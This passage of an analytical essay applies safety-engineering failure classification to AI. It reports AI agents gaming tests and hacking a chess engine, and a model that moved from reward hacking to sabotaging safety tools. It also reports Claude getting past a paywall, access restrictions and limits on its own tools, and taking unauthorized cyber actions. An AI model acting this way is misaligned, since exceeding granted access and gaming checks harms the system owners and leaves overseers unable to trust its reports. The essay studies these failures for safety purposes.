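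Byrnes argues that nobody could write down in advance what an AGI should do if it is to found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist. An AGI in the same position would be valuable because it could do things its owners hadn't thought of.

Byrnes rejects the objection that developers only need to specify what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. He argues that if the AGI obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions, it will find loopholes however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, the single entry "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

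The first half of this dilemma is stronger than the second. A long document can't motivate a system to comply, but a system that is already motivated could learn from it what its developers want. Two conscientious doctors, for example, may disagree about how much to tell a frightened patient, and a page of guidance would settle what their hospital expects. So 300 pages could reduce honest mistakes even if they did nothing about loopholes. Byrnes has a point about the system's motives, which are his main concern.

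Another objection is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can test each version and correct it. Byrnes replies that no safe test resembles a world in which millions of AGIs invent technologies and have a real chance to take power. He compares gradual testing to checking whether a nuclear weapon will ignite the atmosphere by first exploding one with a tenth of the yield, then one with a fifth.

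He calls the practices of high-reliability engineering the bare minimum for getting a new system right the first time, but thinks AI companies lack the ability, culture and time to follow them, and generally the desire. He suspects that an adequate specification would describe an AGI's motivation or disposition instead of its individual actions, and admits that he doesn't know how to write one. He and Achiam therefore agree that AGI needs something like a specification, but disagree about whether people can write a useful one now.

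A commenter on Byrnes's post who broadly agreed with him about AGI pointed out that AI companies already do much of what Achiam wanted. A large part of their safety work is writing a giant specification of how a model should respond to, for example, a request for a bioweapon, a request for medical advice, or a question about whether it is conscious. The specification grows as the models become more capable. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic's latest version was a step towards the specification of motives Byrnes has in mind.

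These documents show that people can write detailed specifications for chatbots, and such specifications may well make chatbots behave better. But the documents can't establish that a model will follow its specification in situations unlike its training. Byrnes distinguishes reliability, which is doing a specific thing in familiar conditions, from robustness, which is continuing to do it in unfamiliar ones. He accepts that language models could become 99.99% reliable, but notes that despite years of work, nobody has built one that users can't trick into breaking its rules.

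Some of the other replies to Byrnes come closer to HSE's methods. One suggests following Leveson and specifying only the unwanted outcomes and the states that could lead to them, rather than everything the system should do. This would shorten the document, but developers would still have to recognise the dangerous states in advance. Another commenter proposes relying on redundancy, since a data centre would run many AIs and only a few might be misaligned. If one AI in a thousand failed, and a second AI checked its work and failed independently at the same rate, both would fail in only one case in a million. But copies of one model share its training, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them, as with Brazendale's systematic faults. The combined risk could then stay close to one in a thousand.

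### HSE's own work on AI

HSE has no separate category of risk for AI, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a trade-press account of a statement HSE released in January 2026. Most of the health and safety law that HSE enforces sets objectives and lets employers decide how to meet them. HSE has also reviewed machinery standards with AI and robotics in mind and studied the use of AI in process safety with support from the UK's AI Security Institute.

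*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reports 247 examples of AI use that HSE collected from its own staff and an anonymous survey. The examples came from 14 sectors and ranged from equipment inspection to autonomous vehicles. Because the survey was open to anyone and respondents varied greatly in their knowledge of AI, the collection is a better guide to the variety of uses than to how common each one is. Many respondents used language models to help with risk assessments. The risks identified include over-reliance on AI and inaccuracies that it introduces into safety assessments. Such an inaccuracy could end up in the specification of a machine that contains no AI.

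Colin Chambers of HSE's Science Division has also adapted four established risk assessment methods to AI in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (2025), a set of slides that doesn't necessarily reflect HSE policy. Chambers applies the methods to a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. In one method, engineers go through a system with a list of guide words and ask how each might apply. Chambers adds words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". With "misinterpretation", for example, engineers would consider whether the vehicle might mistake a reflective floor for open space.

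Another method covers the safety integrity half of the specification. Engineers estimate how often something will go wrong, then multiply that rate by the probability that each layer of protection fails. Chambers assumes that a change in conditions since training causes a dangerous navigation error once in ten years. The target is no more than one collision in 100,000 years.

| Layer of protection | Chance of failing when needed | Independence from the main AI |
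|---|---|---|
| Software that detects anomalies and makes the vehicle safe | 1 in 10 | Doubtful if both learned from similar data |
| Remote override by an operator | 1 in 10 | Depends on fatigue and response time |
| Second collision-avoidance system using lidar (laser ranging) | 1 in 100 | Better, with a different sensor and algorithm |
| Hard-wired emergency stop | 1 in 10 | Independent of the AI software |

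Multiplied together, these figures give one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target. But if the anomaly detector has the same blind spot as the navigation system, it adds nothing and the result only just meets the target. If the operator also reacts too slowly, the rate is one in 10,000 years, ten times too high. Chambers therefore warns that engineers can't assume the layers are independent.

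In this case study, most of the AI-related hazards came from the data pipeline and the algorithms. If training data is a form of specification, as Banks and Ashmore hold, many of these would be specification errors. If training data is part of the implementation, the result is evidence against the idea that AI failures come mainly from specification errors. Chambers listed possible hazards rather than classifying actual accidents, and left out hardware faults, so the case study gives no percentage to compare with HSE's 44%.

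## What failures of AI systems show

Chambers listed hazards that might arise in one small vehicle. Experiments, tests and incidents show failures that have already happened in AI systems, and sometimes show whether a failure began in specification, learning or operation.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a test for a defective objective. List every way the system could behave, score each one by the written objective, and look at the behaviours that come out on top. If people would reject any of them, the objective may be defective:

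argmax G_S(π) ⊄ Π_H

Here π is a way of behaving, G_S(π) is its expected score under the written objective, and Π_H is the set of behaviours that people would accept. An objective can leave out a great deal and still pass if the highest-scoring behaviours are acceptable. But a trained system may not behave in the highest-scoring way, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the objective was bad. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want investigators to determine whether a failure came from specification, learning, execution or their interaction before blaming the objective.

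### Cheating in experiments

In specification gaming, an AI system satisfies the literal objective in a way its designers did not want. In a well-known case, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they can't beat. Ward's *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (2026) gives figures from the August 2025 version of the study. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of its 123 runs.

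In Ward's view, nothing malfunctioned and the models pursued the objective they had. That is right if the objective was a file recording a win, but less clear if it was the English instruction, because winning at chess means winning by the rules, and a model that can hack the game can presumably apply those rules. How to classify the failure depends on whether a specification includes what any competent reader would take for granted. HSE's analysts never faced this question because a contactor cannot infer unstated requirements.

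One way to find out is to write the unstated rule down. *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that gave four leading models a simple sorting task in 24 scenarios, varying the difficulty, the threats and whether the prompt prohibited cheating. When the task was impossible, the agents often cheated to pass the tests, in some cases despite an explicit prohibition. They often acknowledged that they were being dishonest.

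The prompt prohibited cheating, so a missing requirement can't explain the cheating. The task had a different flaw, which was that no program could pass the tests without cheating. An agent could still have stopped and reported that.

There is also good evidence that the people who write the tests are at fault. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied past cases of cheating on benchmarks, the standard tasks that developers use to compare models. They found eight recurring patterns of flaws and turned them into a checklist for benchmark designers. Fixing such flaws would prevent some cheating even if the model were still inclined to cheat.

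### A correct objective and a wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example of goal misgeneralization in a simulated 3D world. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it was sometimes joined by a bot that knew the order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route.

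The researchers then substituted an "anti-expert" bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still followed the bot, steering competently around obstacles while accumulating penalties, and scored far worse than an agent acting at random. It could observe its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. A system that maximised the reward would have abandoned the bot and looked for the right order. Training had included a separate task of predicting the bot's position, but no reward for following the bot.

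The likely remedy here is more varied training; rewriting the reward wouldn't have helped. Another of the experiments suggests this. In it, agents with the same reward collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Those trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting too many shields after the monsters were gone. Those trained on 100 steps experienced some monster-free periods and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

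Banks and Ashmore treat training data as part of the specification, so they could still call both failures specification errors, because the data left out misleading partners and quiet periods. That use of the term is defensible, but it makes the claim that AI fails through bad specification much harder to disprove, since almost any failure of learning can be described as missing data.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. Their example from a more practical system also shows how hard it is to trace a failure. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, a language model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it had seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative even when the question was harmful. But OpenAI had told the people who rated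 its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice, in which case the objective was at fault. Shah and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, even after hearing from one of InstructGPT's developers.

Bengio and colleagues point out that both faults can occur in one system, and a later experiment seems to be an example. In a November 2025 paper, Anthropic described an experimental model that learned to cheat when trained on real coding environments from Claude's development. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The loopholes in the coding tasks were a specification error, while the spread from cheating to sabotage came from how the model learned.

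### The same tasks with different models

In early December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models on identical tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. For example, one agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't file a report.

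OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Since every model had the same scenarios, flaws in the scenarios can't explain these differences. But the differences don't rule out the scenarios as a cause of the cheating, because a model can only cheat if there is an opening. Closing every opening would prevent all of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating, and making it behave like GPT-6.2 Astra would prevent about 99% of it. These figures add up to almost 200%, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the cheating is due to the specification. Under HSE's rule of one primary cause per incident, an analyst would have to choose between the specification and the model, and could defend either choice.

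The gap between models could still reflect specification at an earlier stage. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers must design training tasks carefully to stop models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. OpenAI may have written better training tasks. A model might also cheat less because it can do more of the tasks honestly, or because it recognises that it is being tested. Gray Swan's percentages don't distinguish between these explanations.

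A model's rate of reward hacking also depends on the tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

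The conditions agents work under during operation also matter. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate get away with cheating, 94% cheated.

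Most agents also copied cheats labelled "rejected". This is evidence against treating the copying as another specification problem, in which the agents learned the real standard from the accepted cheat. The cheating also carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did so again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An engineer who checked only the written task, or tested each agent alone, could easily miss this.

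### Accidents and engineering practice

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares the technical problems AI safety researchers discuss with real-world cases. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

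HSE's analysts might have classified the Uber crash under operation and maintenance, with the software as a contributory cause. In the Tesla crash that Dobbe also discusses, the safety board named over-reliance on automation as one of the main causes. The driver could have overridden the system but was not ready to act.

Raji and Dobbe's medical case looks more like a specification error. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Then regulators approved a very effective new drug based on results from 55 patients, 4 of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines for lung cancer changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. When the project closed, no physician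 had trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety researchers neglect errors of engineering practice. The neglected steps they list include specification, as well as task design, construction, validation, integration and maintenance. Their cases are therefore evidence against the narrow claim that AI fails because of wrong objectives, but weaker evidence against HSE's broader idea of specification. Raji and Dobbe chose cases to match particular problems on an existing list, so the mix of cases can't show how common each cause is.

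### Classifying an incident involving Claude

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access restriction or a fee, and got around limits on its own web tool. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and withheld the organisations' names.

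One case that later became public appears to belong to the third kind. Anthropic was using Claude to collect public data for a statistics project, and Claude obtained Georgia vote counts for which the state normally charges a fee. Anthropic stated in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) that nobody had asked Claude to bypass the fee. Claude did not access individual voter records or the registration system.

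An analyst could blame an inadequate functional requirement. If the instructions were only to collect public data, they didn't cover data that had a price, much as the reactor's programmers hadn't considered a fault just after the catalyst was added. Paying the fee, stopping and bypassing the fee might then all be consistent with the objective under the test that Sienicki and Sienicki propose. But blaming the requirement relies on the hindsight that Johnson and Holloway warned about, and the sorting experiment suggests that an extra instruction might not have worked.

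The case for a safety integrity error is stronger. Anthropic presumably wanted Claude to stay within its authorised access and knew that it didn't always do so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that earlier reports on its models had described a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. If the only barrier was the model's own restraint, the arrangement resembled the single-channel interlock, and someone should have set a tolerable failure rate and added an independent barrier. Anthropic has since added measures to block such actions.

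Setting the rate would be difficult, though. HSE defines safety integrity for stated conditions, and Claude's behaviour varies greatly with them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a British test with the models' usual cyber safeguards off. That 21% rate is weak evidence of how often Claude would bypass a fee while collecting statistics.

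The failure was arguably a design error as well. The designers gave Claude live web access without a reliable block on this kind of action, and the state's website also had a weakness. After the October review, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This design change wouldn't have prevented the Georgia case, which arose in ordinary internal work.

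None of these categories describes Claude's tendency to keep going when it meets a restriction. HSE's stages are points at which people make mistakes, whereas this tendency came out of training and no engineer wrote it into a specification or a circuit. An analyst could file it under design and implementation, but that would group rewards for the wrong thing, as in the coding tasks, with training situations that were too narrow, as with the anti-expert. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that traditional hazard analysis works best for systems that don't learn and whose objectives are explicit. It adds that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

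The cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026 show what HSE's scheme would miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. HSE would probably have classed the misconfiguration under installation and commissioning, like the missing ground connection on the gas valve.

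However, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. The British test involved no misconfiguration, because the testers had enabled internet access on purpose. Correcting the connection would have prevented the four incidents, but the behaviour could have recurred in the next system with an open connection.

### Counting AI incidents

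Repeating HSE's study for AI would require a collection of incidents coded by lifecycle stage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is large enough, with 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, but an AI classifier sorted them by type of behaviour. It labelled 43.4% as "overeagerness", 17.2% as destructive actions, 6.6% as unauthorised access and 6.0% as reward hacking, and a report can have several labels. Users posted the reports online, so the collection overrepresents behaviour that people find worth complaining about, and nobody has verified the reports. The 43.4% is close to HSE's 44% by coincidence, since "overeagerness" describes what an agent did, and the cause could be a vague instruction, a badly designed reward or excessive permissions.

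The AI Incident Database has more than 1,000 cases, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). Grey and Segerie also describe an MIT taxonomy that separates risks arising in development from those arising in deployment, which is closer to HSE's approach. But the taxonomy classifies more than 1,600 risks that people have written about, rather than incidents, and many of the risks don't fit into a single category.

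Different analysts would probably also classify the same AI incidents differently. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) expect this even when analysts apply established safety methods to the same sources. A useful dataset would therefore need at least two people to code each case independently, as Lutz and Mikulski did with spacecraft anomalies. The coders would need the AI system's instructions and permissions and some record of its training, which users' public complaints are unlikely to include.
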